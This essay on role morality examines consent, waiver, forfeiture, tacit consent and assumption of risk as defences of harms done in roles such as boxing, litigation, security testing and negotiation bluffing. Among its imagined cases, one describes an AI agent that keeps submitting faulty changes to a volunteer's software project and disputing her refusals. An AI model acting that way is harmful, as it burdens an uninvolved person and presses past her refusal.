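# Consent, Fair Play and Waiver as Justifications for Harm Done in a Role

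## Harms done in a role, and what can be said to the person harmed

Many occupations, sports and institutions have rules that direct or permit some people to harm others. A lawyer may try to destroy a witness's credibility, a boxer may knock a man unconscious, and a soldier may kill. Outside the courtroom, the ring or the war, these acts would be wrong and usually criminal. Philosophers call this subject role morality, and its main question is whether occupying a role can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. A *role occupant* is a person or AI agent acting in a position whose rules direct or permit certain acts. A *practice* is an activity, such as litigation, boxing or a market, whose shared rules assign those positions.

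People who do harm in a role rarely deny it when they hear a complaint. They tend to answer that the person harmed agreed to the practice, benefits from it, or gave up the right to complain. Whether this answer is good depends a great deal on who hears it, so it helps to consider particular listeners.

A boxer takes a legal punch that breaks his nose. A woman's former business partner sues her, and his lawyer, who privately doubts the claim, spends a morning in court making her look like a liar. A shopkeeper loses half her customers to a rival who opened across the road and charges less. A receptionist holds the door for a man in a courier's jacket, who is a security tester her employer hired to see whether staff would let a stranger in. A volunteer who maintains a piece of free software loses a week of evenings to an AI agent that keeps submitting faulty changes to her project and disputing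 her refusals. The agent is a program that carries out a task with little supervision on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, whom the volunteer has never met. These five cases are imaginary, and they are discussed again below.

### Acting for someone else

In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the political philosopher Arthur Isak Applbaum (2000) stated the problem in its general form. His adversaries are lawyers, managers, politicians, officials and journalists who work for one party against another and claim that they are morally permitted to harm the other party. He raises two problems for this claim. The problem of restricted reasons is why a defence lawyer may ignore something anybody else would have to weigh, such as the danger her client will pose once free. The problem of permissible violation is why she may do things to people that would wrong them if she did them on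 her own account.

The usual defence of letting people in a role act on restricted reasons is a division of moral labour. Each side attends to its own concern and the system as a whole takes everything into account, much as a market of selfish traders may still serve buyers well. Applbaum raises two objections. First, someone has to show how the system produces good results, such as how a misleading campaign advertisement leads to legitimate government. Second, even if the system works, that does not settle how a person inside it should act, and lawmakers can be right to allow something that a practitioner would be wrong to do. For example, it may be good for a society that people hold many conflicting beliefs, some of them false, but that gives nobody a reason to adopt or spread a false belief.

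To examine the question of permission, Applbaum invents two countries, Badland and Roland. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage and harm others whenever no penalty deters them. Avarice talks Bully into buying a worthless painting, Bully dumps toxic waste near Cutthroat's backyard, and Cutthroat refuses to repay a loan from Avarice. Applbaum allows that strict enough laws might make Badland a just society, though nobody would admire its people. In Roland, each inhabitant hands his or her affairs to a trustee and serves as trustee for someone else. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono and thinks she owes it to Arista to get the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that lets Bono get rid of his poisons quickly, at some risk to Comity's health. Bono manipulates the legal system to free Comity from her debt to Arista. Roland has all of Badland's conflicts, tricks and injuries,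 but its inhabitants are proud of their virtue.

One may think better of Comity for selling to Bono out of duty rather than greed, but that doesn't help Bono, who still owns a worthless painting.

Applbaum calls this the problem of hired hands. How can a professional be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong if she did it for herself? Her promise to the client cannot create the obligation, since a contract killer also makes a promise. The other common defence is to redescribe the act, by saying that the tester "ran an assessment" rather than lied to the receptionist, or that the role acted and the man did nothing. Thomas Nagel acknowledged the appeal of this last idea in *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, where he observed that crimes committed by people in political, military and economic roles often do not seem fully attributable to the individual. Applbaum replies that redescribing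 an act does not make the original description false. A broken promise is still a broken promise when a business calls it the nonperformance of a contract.

The Roland example makes Applbaum's case easier because its trusteeships serve no purpose. Courts and markets do serve one, and a lawyer may fairly say that her permission comes from the worth of the practice, not merely from having a client. The example therefore shows only that acting for another person does not by itself remove the harm or the complaint. Applbaum similarly limits his conclusion, holding that roles "ordinarily" cannot create such permissions. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell reports that the first generation of philosophers of legal ethics tended to agree with him that professional rules do not relieve lawyers of the need to justify their acts in ordinary moral terms. *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, by Luban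 and Wendel, describes a second wave that turned its attention away from the conflict between ordinary morality and the lawyer's role.

### Harm, wrong and the loss of a right

A *harm* sets back someone's interests, while a *wrong* gives someone a justified complaint against the person who did it. The two often occur together, but not always. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate is harmed but has no justified complaint. A man who lets himself into a stranger's empty house, naps on the sofa and leaves no trace has wronged the owner but, on most views, harmed nobody. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg noted that the law usually counts a setback as a harm only when people cause it, although an earthquake or a plague does enormous harm in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense suits this problem better because it leaves open who, if anyone, is at fault.

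Most complaints about harm rest on a *claim-right*, a right that corresponds to a duty someone else owes to the holder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of an employee's right to her wages, which her employer owes her a duty to pay. The entry follows the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in distinguishing claims from privileges. A person has a privilege to do something, such as pick up a shell on a beach, when she has no duty to refrain from it. Wherever one person has a privilege, someone else lacks a claim. If the shopkeeper's rival has a privilege to charge less, she never had a right to his restraint, so nobody needs to show that she gave it up.

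Where a claim-right does exist, its holder can lift it. *Consent* is a voluntary and sufficiently informed act by which a person permits what would otherwise violate their claim-right. Randall (2020) points out in *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* that cutting someone open and removing an organ would be a grave assault without the patient's agreement, but is ordinary surgery with it.

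*Waiver* is the deliberate giving up of a claim-right or of the power to enforce it, often before the event. In William Bell's example in *Rights Reclamation*, a boxer waives his right against his opponent's punches during a match and regains it when the match ends. Much consent is waiver in this sense, but waiver also includes cases where a person keeps the right and gives up only the remedy, as a customer does by signing a promise never to sue. Waiving a claim does not destroy it. An owner who lets a friend use her computer waives her claim against that friend, but if she abandons the computer, she has no claim left against anyone.

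*Forfeiture* is the loss of a claim-right through one's own conduct, without intending to give it up. In another of Bell's examples, Brad threatens to shoot Olivia, who has done nothing to him, and so loses his right that she not injure him in self-defence. *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (2016) attributes the loss to the attacker's voluntary choice to violate another's rights. He loses only his claim against injuries that the defender knows will prevent the violation, not his right to life as a whole. Randall treats forfeiture as one way of waiving a right, but the two are better kept separate, because Brad never agreed to anything and forfeiture of this kind presupposes misconduct. Of the five people, only the woman in court could plausibly have forfeited something, and only if she did cheat her partner.

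Bell thinks that weighty enough considerations can also override a right that a person still holds. The act may then be permissible, but the person harmed may have a claim to an apology or compensation, which the consenting patient lacks.

### Applbaum's pairs

Applbaum's test case is a political candidate whose strategist distorts an opponent's record to smear her. He lists twelve claims that the two of them might make, and pairs those that people easily mistake for each other.

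| Might hold, but justifies little | Would justify much, but does not hold |
|---|---|
| Expectation: opponents expect slander, and voters expect deception | Consent: opponents and voters consent to these things |
| Rules of the game: the rules of politics permit them | Fair play: fairness to the players morally permits them |
| Increased net benefit: they do more good than harm in total | Pareto superiority: they burden nobody on balance, and benefit some |
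| No difference: someone else would do the same | Self-defeat: someone else would do it more viciously |
| Role obligation: the strategist's role requires it | Moral obligation: morality requires strategists to obey their role |
| Selflessness: a strategist should set aside her own interests | Person neutrality: she should set aside her own moral judgments |

He argues that the right-hand claim does not follow from the left-hand one in any pair. The top three rows matter most to the person harmed, and the mistaken inference has a different cause in each.

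An expectation is a belief about what will happen, while consent changes what other people may do. Someone who walks home through a street known for muggings expects trouble but hasn't given anyone permission to mug them. The receptionist may have attended a training session about impostors in courier's jackets, which gave her a reason to be careful but didn't give the impostor permission to deceive her.

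Applbaum defends practice positivism, the idea that the rules of practices and roles have no necessary moral content. On this view, a rule that permits a harm does not by itself justify it. His example is Charles-Henri Sanson, executioner of Paris under Louis XVI, who kept the post through the Revolution and executed members of each defeated faction with the same professional detachment. Sanson's skill at his job does little to settle whether he was justified. Randall offers a case from espionage. Torture was an accepted part of the game of court intrigue in sixteenth-century England, but it would be odd to conclude that a courtier on the rack had agreed to it. A principle of fair play would supply the moral premise that the rules lack, since it concerns what people owe one another when they willingly accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme. Applbaum thinks it the most promising ground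 for some permissions to harm in a role.

A change has a net benefit if its total gains exceed its total losses, and it is Pareto superior if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Suppose the new shop saves its customers a total of £50,000 a year and costs the old shopkeeper £20,000. The net benefit is £30,000, but on these figures the change is not Pareto superior, because the shopkeeper is worse off. She might still come out ahead overall, perhaps because competition lowers the prices she pays at other shops, but that would need separate evidence.

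Applbaum says the same conclusion holds for every adversary practice, not only politics. If boxing counts as such a practice, that goes too far, because a boxer very plausibly consents to legal punches rather than merely expecting them. It is safer to use the pairs of claims to check each practice separately, asking which of the two claims the facts support.

### To the victim, or to the world at large

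Applbaum considers what each person could accept, instead of adding up benefits and burdens, because he reasons from contractualism, the view that an act that burdens someone needs a justification she would accept if she were reasonable. He does not try to prove this view. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its results are best overall, and Applbaum concedes that if a straightforward version of their theory is true, there is no deep moral objection to an adversary profession whose total benefits equal its total burdens.

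In *War and Massacre*, Nagel (1972) tried to explain the contractualist view by imagining what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell a man he leaves behind in a fire that he has to go and save the others. A surgeon can tell an unwilling child that the operation is for her own good. But a torturer cannot seriously ask a prisoner to understand that his fingernails must be pulled out because the names of his confederates are essential. The torturer's reason may be true, but Nagel objects that it is really addressed to the world at large and not to the prisoner.

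Nagel reports the consequentialist's reply that, if the stakes were high enough, he would justify the torture to the prisoner's face and expect a reasonable prisoner to see the point. This reply has force because the people whom the names would save are persons too, and a rule that forbids the lesser evil leaves them to suffer the greater one. It is unclear why the prisoner's complaint should count for more than theirs, and Nagel himself calls his position paradoxical on this point. His examples also show that a justification can cite the good of other people without being ruled out, since the rescuer cites it just as the torturer does. The difference is that the rescuer leaves a man to the fire, while the torturer does something to his victim, and a straightforward consequentialist gives that difference no weight of its own. Nagel answers that treating someone horribly creates a special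 relation to him, which one may have to defend by pointing to something within that relation. He admits that this suggestion needs much more development.

We can examine the usual defences of harm done in a role without settling that dispute. "You agreed to this" and "you gain from it too" are reasons addressed to a particular person. A consequentialist can treat agreement as evidence that people expect to gain, but if only the total benefit mattered, a lawyer or a competitor could justify the harm by citing that alone. People who defend themselves with these reasons have accepted that they owe the person harmed an answer, and it is fair to ask whether the answer is true of that person.

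The boxer consented to something, though perhaps not to every injury a bout can cause. The receptionist consented to take a job, and the defendant did not choose to be in court, since somebody sued her. Fair play depends on whether the person harmed benefits from the practice. The shopkeeper probably gains from competition among her own suppliers, and the defendant from living where courts settle disputes, but it is hard to say what the software maintainer gains from a stranger's agent. An employment contract, or the terms of the website that hosts the maintainer's project, might contain a clause that could be read as a waiver. A waiver also requires a right to give up, and the shopkeeper never had a right to her customers' loyalty. It is much less clear whether the maintainer has a right that strangers keep their agents from taking up her evenings, and she is the only one of the five who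 may not have joined anything the agent's principal could cite as a justification.

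## When joining an activity counts as consent to its harms

A boxer who complains about his broken nose will probably hear that he knew what boxing was when he climbed into the ring. Litigants, employees and candidates for office hear much the same when they complain. The reply is an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. You joined this practice.
2. Anyone who joins a practice consents to its rules.
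3. The rules of this practice permit the harm that you suffered.
4. Anyone who consents to a set of rules consents to every harm that the rules permit.
5. So you consented to this harm.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. All four premises are plausible when a boxer complains of a legal punch. In other cases they are doubtful, and which one fails depends on how the person came to take part in the practice, what she knew, and what the other person did to her.

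Consent is valid when it lifts the other person's duty. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require that the person consenting be competent (able to make her own decisions), act voluntarily, and understand what she is authorising. Two further questions are whether consent is an act or a state of mind, and which acts it permits, called its *scope*.

### An act or a state of mind

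Heidi Hurd, reviewing Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, remarked that every day consent turns trespasses into dinner parties and batteries into football games. Philosophers disagree about what consent requires of the host or the player. Tom Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, sorts their answers into two groups. On the Mental View, consent takes place entirely in the mind. Writing about sex, Hurd takes it to be an intention that the encounter happen, Westen takes it to be acquiescence, and Larry Alexander takes it to be an intention to forgo any complaint. On the Behavioral View, consent requires outward behaviour. Dougherty defends a version in which the behaviour must always be public and, when the stakes are high, must communicate the consent.

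On the Mental View, people can consent just by deciding to. Its defenders argue that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, which, as Woodard explains in a *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, is easier if they need not also communicate their decisions. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, accept that a promise needs communication but deny that consent does. Dougherty argues that consent matters because someone can cite it to justify his conduct to the person who gave it, and a purely private decision seems a poor justification. He doesn't require that the person it permits to act noticed the consent, though, and Woodard objects that people can hardly justify themselves by consent they knew nothing about.

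Alexander and colleagues also charge that Dougherty must treat two different men alike. One has sex with a woman who wants him to but has not told him so, and the other with a woman he knows is unwilling. Neither woman has communicated consent, and both men know it. In their example the willing woman puts up some resistance, so Dougherty substitutes a case more favourable to their view. Sid and Sara are shy and inexperienced, each wants to have sex with the other, and they do, though neither has tried to communicate it. Dougherty accepts that this is non-consensual, because failing to protest is too ambiguous to count as consent. But he denies that Sid's conduct is as bad as that of a man who acts against a woman's will, and suggests that the law could leave Sid alone or treat his conduct as a lesser offence. This answers the charge about equal blame, but it still implies that Sid acted impermissibly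 towards a woman who wanted what he did, which defenders of the Mental View will find hard to believe. Dougherty observes that philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same case, so more examples probably won't settle the matter.

The dispute matters for people who join a practice silently. Suppose two newcomers walk onto a field and join a game of American football without a word. One has decided not to complain about tackles. The other thinks tackling is brutish and has privately decided that anyone who tackles him wrongs him. On the Mental View, only the first has consented, though nobody on the field could tell them apart, and a player who tackles the second wrongs him but isn't to blame for it. On the Behavioral View, both have plausibly consented, provided everyone there understands walking on as agreeing to play. Conduct without words can certainly count as consent.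 Strudler (2023) points out in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* that someone who waves a visitor into his office has consented to her entering.

The Behavioral View may therefore be the more convenient one for a role occupant whose victims joined by some conspicuous act, but it is much less convenient when the person harmed merely failed to object, as Sara did. Dougherty reports that Victor Tadros takes a position in between, requiring only an attempt to communicate. On that view, it matters whether the newcomer walked onto the field partly to tell the others something.

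Applbaum considered a player who joins a game in which tackling is allowed, wearing a sign on his shirt that says he does not consent to being tackled. Applbaum declined to say whether this player consents. Strudler thinks he clearly does not, because he is at best equivocating, and equivocal consent is not consent. If Strudler is right, someone can join a practice without consenting to its rules, even when the practice is a simple game whose rules he knows perfectly well. The other players may still be permitted to tackle him. They might argue that he assumed the risk, which is a different defence from consent, and they could also have refused to let him play.

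### Knowing and being able to decide

Millum and Bromwich argue that to give valid consent, a person must understand three things: that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. They regard this as a minimal requirement, but many people who join a practice could not meet it. The receptionist understood that she was taking a job. Unless somebody told her, she did not know that she was also agreeing to let strangers lie to her at the front desk, and she had no chance to refuse.

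A weaker standard is that she should have known. Stephen Puryear (2019) adopts it in *Consent by Residence* to defend the old idea that adults consent to a state's authority by living in it. Few residents have thought of living in a state as consenting to anything, so he asks only whether one could reasonably expect them to realise that they are consenting. One of his examples is a sign he saw at a port terminal in Barbados, announcing that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to inspection. He read it and went in because he wanted to reach the city. He did not intend to consent to a search or to communicate consent, but he thinks he would have had no complaint if officers had searched him.

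Walking past a sign into a port terminal seems to count as consent to the condition on the sign, because the port authorities may keep people out and so may attach a condition to letting them in. If a gang posted a notice on a public street saying that pedestrians consent to robbery, someone who read it and walked on would not have consented. The members of a boxing club may set conditions on sparring, as the port authorities may on entry, since nobody has a right to spar with them. Politicians who announce that anyone standing for office accepts slander are more like the gang, because citizens are entitled to stand without their permission.

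Puryear also takes up an argument by the philosopher Harry Beran that closely resembles the first two premises above. Beran argues that adults who stay in a state accept membership of it, and that accepting membership of a rule-governed association, without coercion or deception, obliges one to obey its rules. The political philosopher A. John Simmons doubted that ordinary people believe they accept membership by staying. Puryear replies that educated adults know they submit to another government's authority when they travel, and that it is a small step from there to seeing that they consent to their own by remaining. But submitting to an authority is not the same as consenting to it. A tourist may believe that French law applies to her in France whether she agrees to it or not, and in that case she has no reason to conclude that she consents to her own government by remaining in her country.

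Beran's principle also concerns obeying rules, which is different from permitting harms. A new member of a boxing club takes on a duty not to hit below the belt, but it doesn't follow that he has given up his complaint against every blow above it.

Joining an activity can count as consent to its harms only if the person is capable of deciding whether to join. In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward mentions a child who consents to hard labour, and whose consent creates no obligation. Children also join sports and other activities that can injure them, but their joining does not amount to consent, even if they were eager and knew the rules. An adult can lose the capacity to decide partway through an activity. A boxer concussed in the fourth round may be unable to judge whether to go on, so any permission for the remaining rounds has to come from what he agreed to beforehand.

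### Silence and the chance to refuse

People often join a practice without an act as definite as climbing into a boxing ring. They stay or keep quiet, and others infer that they agree. Actual consent given this way, through conduct or silence rather than words, is called *tacit consent*.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government. Because many people had never expressly agreed to theirs, he held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway." But the traveller's obligation lasts only while he enjoys the place, and it no more makes him a member of the society than staying in a family's house makes him one of the family. Locke thought only an express promise could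 make him a member. So even if Locke was right about the highway, a person who merely turns up where a practice is going on has not joined it in Locke's sense, and owes obedience only while he is there.

David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that most people had consented even tacitly to their government. He argued that tacit consent is possible only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and people born under a government usually think they owe it allegiance by birth. The person must also have a real choice. Hume asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave his country. He compared the claim that such a person consents by staying to the claim that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the master's rule by remaining aboard, although he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and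 dying.

The sleeping man did not join anything, so the first premise is false in his case. One could say that the peasant belongs to his country and takes part in its life, but it doesn't follow that he consents. Hume thought the truest tacit consent of this kind came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. The foreigner resembles the boxer because both came in from outside, knew the terms and could have stayed away.

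When does silence count, then? Simmons (1976), in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, described a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, that attendance is mandatory, and asks whether there are any objections. Nobody speaks, and in Simmons's view they have all consented. He set conditions on this:

- The members must be aware of what is going on and of what their silence will mean.
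- They must have a reasonable period in which objections are invited or plainly appropriate.
- It must be clear when that period ends.
- The means of objecting must be reasonable and reasonably easy.
- The consequences of objecting must not be extremely detrimental to the person who objects.

Silence shows consent only if people can object without serious harm. If a chairman asks objectors to signal by cutting off an arm at the elbow, their silence doesn't show that they agree. Ordinary board meetings easily meet conditions like this, but *Tacit consent individual will and political obligation*, an essay from the International Association for Political Science Students, argues that they are strict enough to make tacit consent an unstable basis for political obligation.

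Edward questions the first condition. Suppose one board member was daydreaming and missed the announcement. The others might well tell him that he didn't object, so he consented and has to come. Edward thinks they could be right, because it was the member's own fault that he wasn't listening. He adds that a person who deliberately joins a board may accept that his later silences will count against him, whatever he intends by them. This gives some support to the idea that joining changes what a person's later conduct means. But the daydreamer loses only a Tuesday morning. If the chairman had proposed that members settle their disputes by boxing, it is hard to believe that inattention would have given anyone permission to hit the daydreamer. Dougherty similarly doubts that someone could justify having sex with another person by appealing to that person's negligence.

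Simmons's last two conditions together require that people have a real way to refuse without losing too much. Suppose the captain of an amateur touch football team announces that it will switch to full tackling next week and asks for objections. A player who says nothing and turns up next week has plausibly consented, since he could have objected or left the team without losing much. On a professional team, where the players' wages and perhaps their visas depend on staying, the same silence would be much weaker evidence that anyone agreed.

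Puryear thinks critics make too much of how hard it is to leave. He borrows a case from Locke in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he longs to talk to. The man can't leave, but he stays willingly, so his staying is voluntary. Puryear argues that most residents of liberal democracies likewise want to live where they do and would stay even if leaving were easy. Simmons grants that a person can choose freely without alternatives, but he denies that "consent" binds when people give it only because they have no alternative, especially if others removed the alternatives in order to get it. Puryear is probably right that many people stay gladly. But enjoying the conversation doesn't mean the man has agreed to whatever the person who locked the door does next. Puryear says he is claiming only that residents willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority, so he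 still needs some reason to treat remaining as a sign of consent.

A harder objection to the requirement is that a patient with a burst appendix cannot refuse surgery without dying, yet nobody thinks her consent is invalid. Her case differs from that of the man on the ship in two ways. The surgeon did not cause or worsen her illness to get her agreement, whereas the ship's master may be relying on a predicament that his own crew created. She also said yes, so we have her word for what she decided. When a person says nothing, others have to infer the decision from silence, and they can do that only if an unwilling person would have behaved differently. An unwilling person would also have kept quiet if refusing meant ruin. Tacit consent therefore requires an easier way to refuse than express consent does.

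### The ugly aspects of an activity

Someone who freely and knowingly joins a practice consents to something, but it remains to be shown that she consented to a particular harm. Strudler imagines someone who desperately needs a lift and asks Marcello for one. She knows that he sometimes drives drunk and hopes that he is sober today. He isn't, and he crashes and injures her. She agreed unequivocally to ride with him, but she still has a complaint against him, because she did not consent to his drunkenness or recklessness. Strudler concludes that consenting to an activity does not entail consenting to its ugly aspects. If someone hates a feature of a worthwhile activity and tolerates it only because it is practically unavoidable, her consent need not extend to that feature.

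No sensible rule about giving lifts permits drunk driving, so the case of Marcello's passenger doesn't quite test the premise that consent to rules covers every harm the rules permit. The argument from joining fails earlier in her case, at the claim that the rules allow what the driver did, as it does for a boxer whose opponent bites him. Strudler also applies his conclusion to people who buy a car and dislike the dealer's tactics. This case is more telling, since many people regard some of those tactics as within the rules. The buyer has agreed to bargain, but it doesn't follow that he has agreed to everything that bargainers customarily do.

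Strudler's test seems too broad. Some boxers must hate the punches, and a patient may dread the scar, yet both have consented to them, so dislike alone can't put a harm outside a person's consent. A better explanation looks at what the person's words or conduct conveyed. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the book Woodard reviews, Dougherty argues that consent covers an act when the evidence sufficiently supports reading it that way, including evidence that the other person has a duty to gather. Woodard gives the example of a friend who has permission to stay in her summer house and wonders whether he may bring his dog. He should consider what such invitations usually include and what he knows of her, and he can ask. On this account, a patient's consent to surgery covers the scar because patients know that surgeons cut. Marcello had no grounds for taking "please drive me" as permission to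 drive her while drunk, and he could have told her that he had been drinking.

The same account also limits how far people can narrow their consent through private reservations. If Woodard tells her friend to bring his dog, imagining a golden retriever, and he arrives with a Labrador, she has permitted the Labrador, even if she privately intended to exclude Labradors. Likewise, someone who enters a boxing ring with a silent reservation about left hooks has still consented to them. Defenders of the Mental View can reply that consent covers only what the person meant to permit, and that the friend is not to blame for bringing the Labrador.

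Woodard complains that Dougherty's principle is very demanding to apply, because one has to weigh conventions, past dealings, personality and how bad a mistake would be. In boxing, a rule book and a referee settle much of this. In politics and business, the parties may disagree about what the conventions are, and the person who claims that a convention permits some harm has often just caused it.

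Consent does not justify some harms, even when everyone understands and has accepted the rules. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, notes that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave or to let someone kill you. Randall's courtier on the rack would have had a complaint even if he had willingly accepted every rule of court intrigue.

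The rules of an activity often permit harms that a person could consent to. For these, it helps to ask whether the harm is part of the activity or only tends to accompany it. A candidate for office has agreed to risk losing and to have opponents attack her record, because both are part of an election. Lies about her record are also common, but voters could choose between candidates without them, so by this test she has not agreed to them by running. The test is only a rough guide. Boxers could fight without punches to the head, yet a boxer who enters an ordinary professional bout has surely consented to them, because everyone in the sport understands a bout to include them and he gave no sign of meaning anything else.

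## Assuming a risk without consenting to it: bluffing by human and AI negotiators

In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968, Albert Carr argued that business, like poker, is a game with its own ethics. A poker player may bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand, and nobody thinks worse of him for it. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes Carr's remark that no one expects poker to follow "the ethical principles preached in churches."

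If Carr is right, someone who complains that a salesman lied to him has misunderstood what he himself was doing. The usual reconstruction of the argument closely resembles the boxer's case: negotiation is a game, its rules let players lie, and whoever plays consents to its rules. Carr left it unclear how far this permission extends. Many philosophers who replied to him have discussed lies about a *reservation price*, the worst price that a buyer or seller will accept.

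### Whether anyone can consent to a lie

In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood (2021) objects that consent of this kind would defeat the purpose of lying. He imagines Zach, who sells packaging machines to the pharmaceutical industry. Nobody has asked about the newest model, and Zach's boss would almost give one away to see it in use. When Abe, a regular customer, wants a discount, Zach replies that other customers are very interested and that his boss won't allow a discount. They later settle on 20 per cent off over a beer.

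If the two men had tacitly agreed that Zach may lie, saying so aloud should do no harm, since both already accept it. But if Zach adds to each claim that it may or may not be true, he tells Abe nothing, and Abe might as well ignore him and ask for a number. Zach hopes that Abe will believe him, at least partly, so Sherwood concludes that Zach cannot also think they have agreed that he may lie.

Some Kantian moral philosophers make a related argument, that consenting to a lie seems to make the lie impossible. Strudler illustrates it with a lie about whether it is raining. Consent must be informed, so you could consent to the lie only if you knew whether it was raining, and then the lie could not deceive you.

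Strudler replies that a person can consent to being lied to without knowing which statement will be the lie. For example, you could give me permission to tell you one lie in the next five minutes, and I could then make many statements, only one of them a lie. His main counterexample is Liar, Liar, a parlour game in which players score points by getting others to believe false statements about their own lives. The rules require lying, so it would be absurd for a player to complain halfway through that he had never agreed to be lied to.

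The parlour game shows that people can consent to lies. It is a weaker answer to Sherwood, because nobody playing it needs the information, whereas Abe needs to know whether another buyer is interested. Still, a statement can convey more than Sherwood allows, even when everyone knows it may be false. A poker bet gives the other players some information even though it may be a bluff, partly because the bluffer loses chips when somebody calls. A seller who refuses to go lower also risks losing the sale, so his refusal conveys some information.

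The philosophers Strudler and Sherwood agree that negotiators mostly don't consent to being lied to. Strudler sees no sign that people want to be lied to in business or try to convey that they accept it. Sherwood points to naive teenagers buying used cars and to managers who negotiate because their jobs require it. He grants that someone haggling in a tourist bazaar may consent, if grudgingly, since everybody there expects lies and nobody needs the goods. He also notes that poker affects only the people at the table, while a higher price for a packaging machine may raise the price of medicines for patients who were never asked.

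There is better evidence that people tolerate and expect such lies. Sherwood cites a British survey about fifty kinds of unethical consumer behaviour, six of which involved lying. Respondents thought lying about one's finances while haggling over a new car was less wrong than any of the other lies except lying about one's age to get a pint of beer. In a simulated purchase, 96 business students played a vehicle manufacturer who knew that the part they were buying would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 55 per cent lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. These results suggest that experienced negotiators know they may be deceived, but can't show that anyone agreed to it.

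### Exposing oneself to a risk

Strudler thinks that this knowledge can justify some bluffing without consent, through *assumption of risk*. A person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to leave the risk with her. If the risk then materialises, she presumptively has no reasonable complaint. On Strudler's account, consent requires communication but assumption of risk does not. Someone who ignores a sign about dangerous beasts and sneaks in for fun may have assumed the risk that they attack him, although he has communicated nothing to anyone.

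The best case for distinguishing between assuming a risk and consenting to it is Puritanical Paolo, who disapproves of bluffing. He tells a table of poker players that it is wrong of them to lie, tells them not to lie to him, and says he does not consent to it. They laugh, and he joins the game anyway. Paolo has explicitly refused consent, but it still seems acceptable to bluff him. He knew what the others would do and could have stayed away, and it would be unfair to expect them to change their game for him.

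Strudler says the same about Applbaum's football player, whose shirt announces that he does not consent to being tackled. This case is harder because a tackle can break his collarbone, and it is less obvious that someone who explicitly refuses permission loses his complaint about that. The other players could also stop and send him off the field. If that would take only a few minutes, it isn't clear that fairness favours tackling him. Paolo's opponents could also have refused to deal him in, but they put only his money at risk.

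The case of Ida, a factory worker, shows why Strudler needs the second condition. She knowingly and voluntarily disables a flimsy safety device on a dangerous machine, and the machine injures her. Courts have refused to hold that workers like her assumed the risk because, they said, the manufacturer should have made a more foolproof device. Strudler thinks this reasonable. If management had gone to great lengths to make the machine safe and Ida had needed extraordinary persistence to disable the device, he would say that she had assumed the risk. He admits he cannot say exactly how safe the machine must be.

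Strudler takes the fairness condition from the legal scholar Avihay Dorfman. As Strudler reports him, Dorfman argues that a victim's choice to run a risk can shift responsibility to her from the person who negligently injured her, but only if she chose under conditions that make the shift fair. Dorfman offers this as a liberal-egalitarian reading of assumption of risk, meant to strike a fair balance between the powerful and the less powerful.

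According to Strudler, perhaps most scholars and judges now think that concepts such as comparative negligence should replace the doctrine of assumption of risk or already have. Comparative negligence divides a loss between the parties based on how careless each was. Much of the scepticism about assumption of risk comes from a suspicion that it shifts costs from corporations to consumers and workers. Strudler agrees with Kenneth Simons, who argues that the proposed replacements tacitly rely on the idea they are meant to replace.

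Dividing a loss according to how careless each party was makes sense for Ida's accident, in which she and the manufacturer may both have been at fault, but it works poorly for bluffing, because the bluffer acts on purpose and the person who believes him may have been careful. Still, the sceptics expose a weakness in the moral argument. If we must first decide whether it is fair to leave a buyer exposed to lies, then saying that she "assumed the risk" may add little to that decision. Bluffing is fair in poker because the game would be pointless without it, and someone who defends lying in business needs a comparable reason.

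### A seller who would take 80,000

In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) borrows the standard example, a house sale, from Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton. A seller tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept, when he would take $80,000. Carson argues that this usually isn't a lie, because people in our society don't guarantee the truth of what they say about their negotiating positions. He thinks such a bluff is usually permissible if the seller has good reason to believe that the buyer is misstating her position too, and usually wrong otherwise.

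Strudler accepts that bluffing is lying and defends it as part of a fair solution to a problem that both parties share. Each needs some idea of the other's limit to know whether a deal is possible, but whoever reveals a limit first gives the other an advantage. If both exaggerate, each has some protection and can work out roughly where the other stands as the offers move.

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $92,000. If both were candid, they might split the difference at $86,000. If she believes the seller's lie and pays $90,000, it costs her $4,000 compared with that price, though she still pays $2,000 less than the house is worth to her. She could have bluffed too, by insisting that she couldn't go above $82,000. But if her limit were $87,000, she would believe him and walk away, and they would lose a joint gain of $7,000.

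Something like this happened to Strudler in Madrid. He wanted a taxi to move about ten boxes, and the driver said there were far too many to carry. Strudler believed him, paid the metered fare and later rented a car, while the driver left cursing him for not bargaining. Strudler treats the driver's claim as an informative lie, a dramatic way of conveying that the trip would be expensive. But Strudler didn't understand this at the time and the driver lost the job, so the story is at least as good an example of how such lies can prevent a deal.

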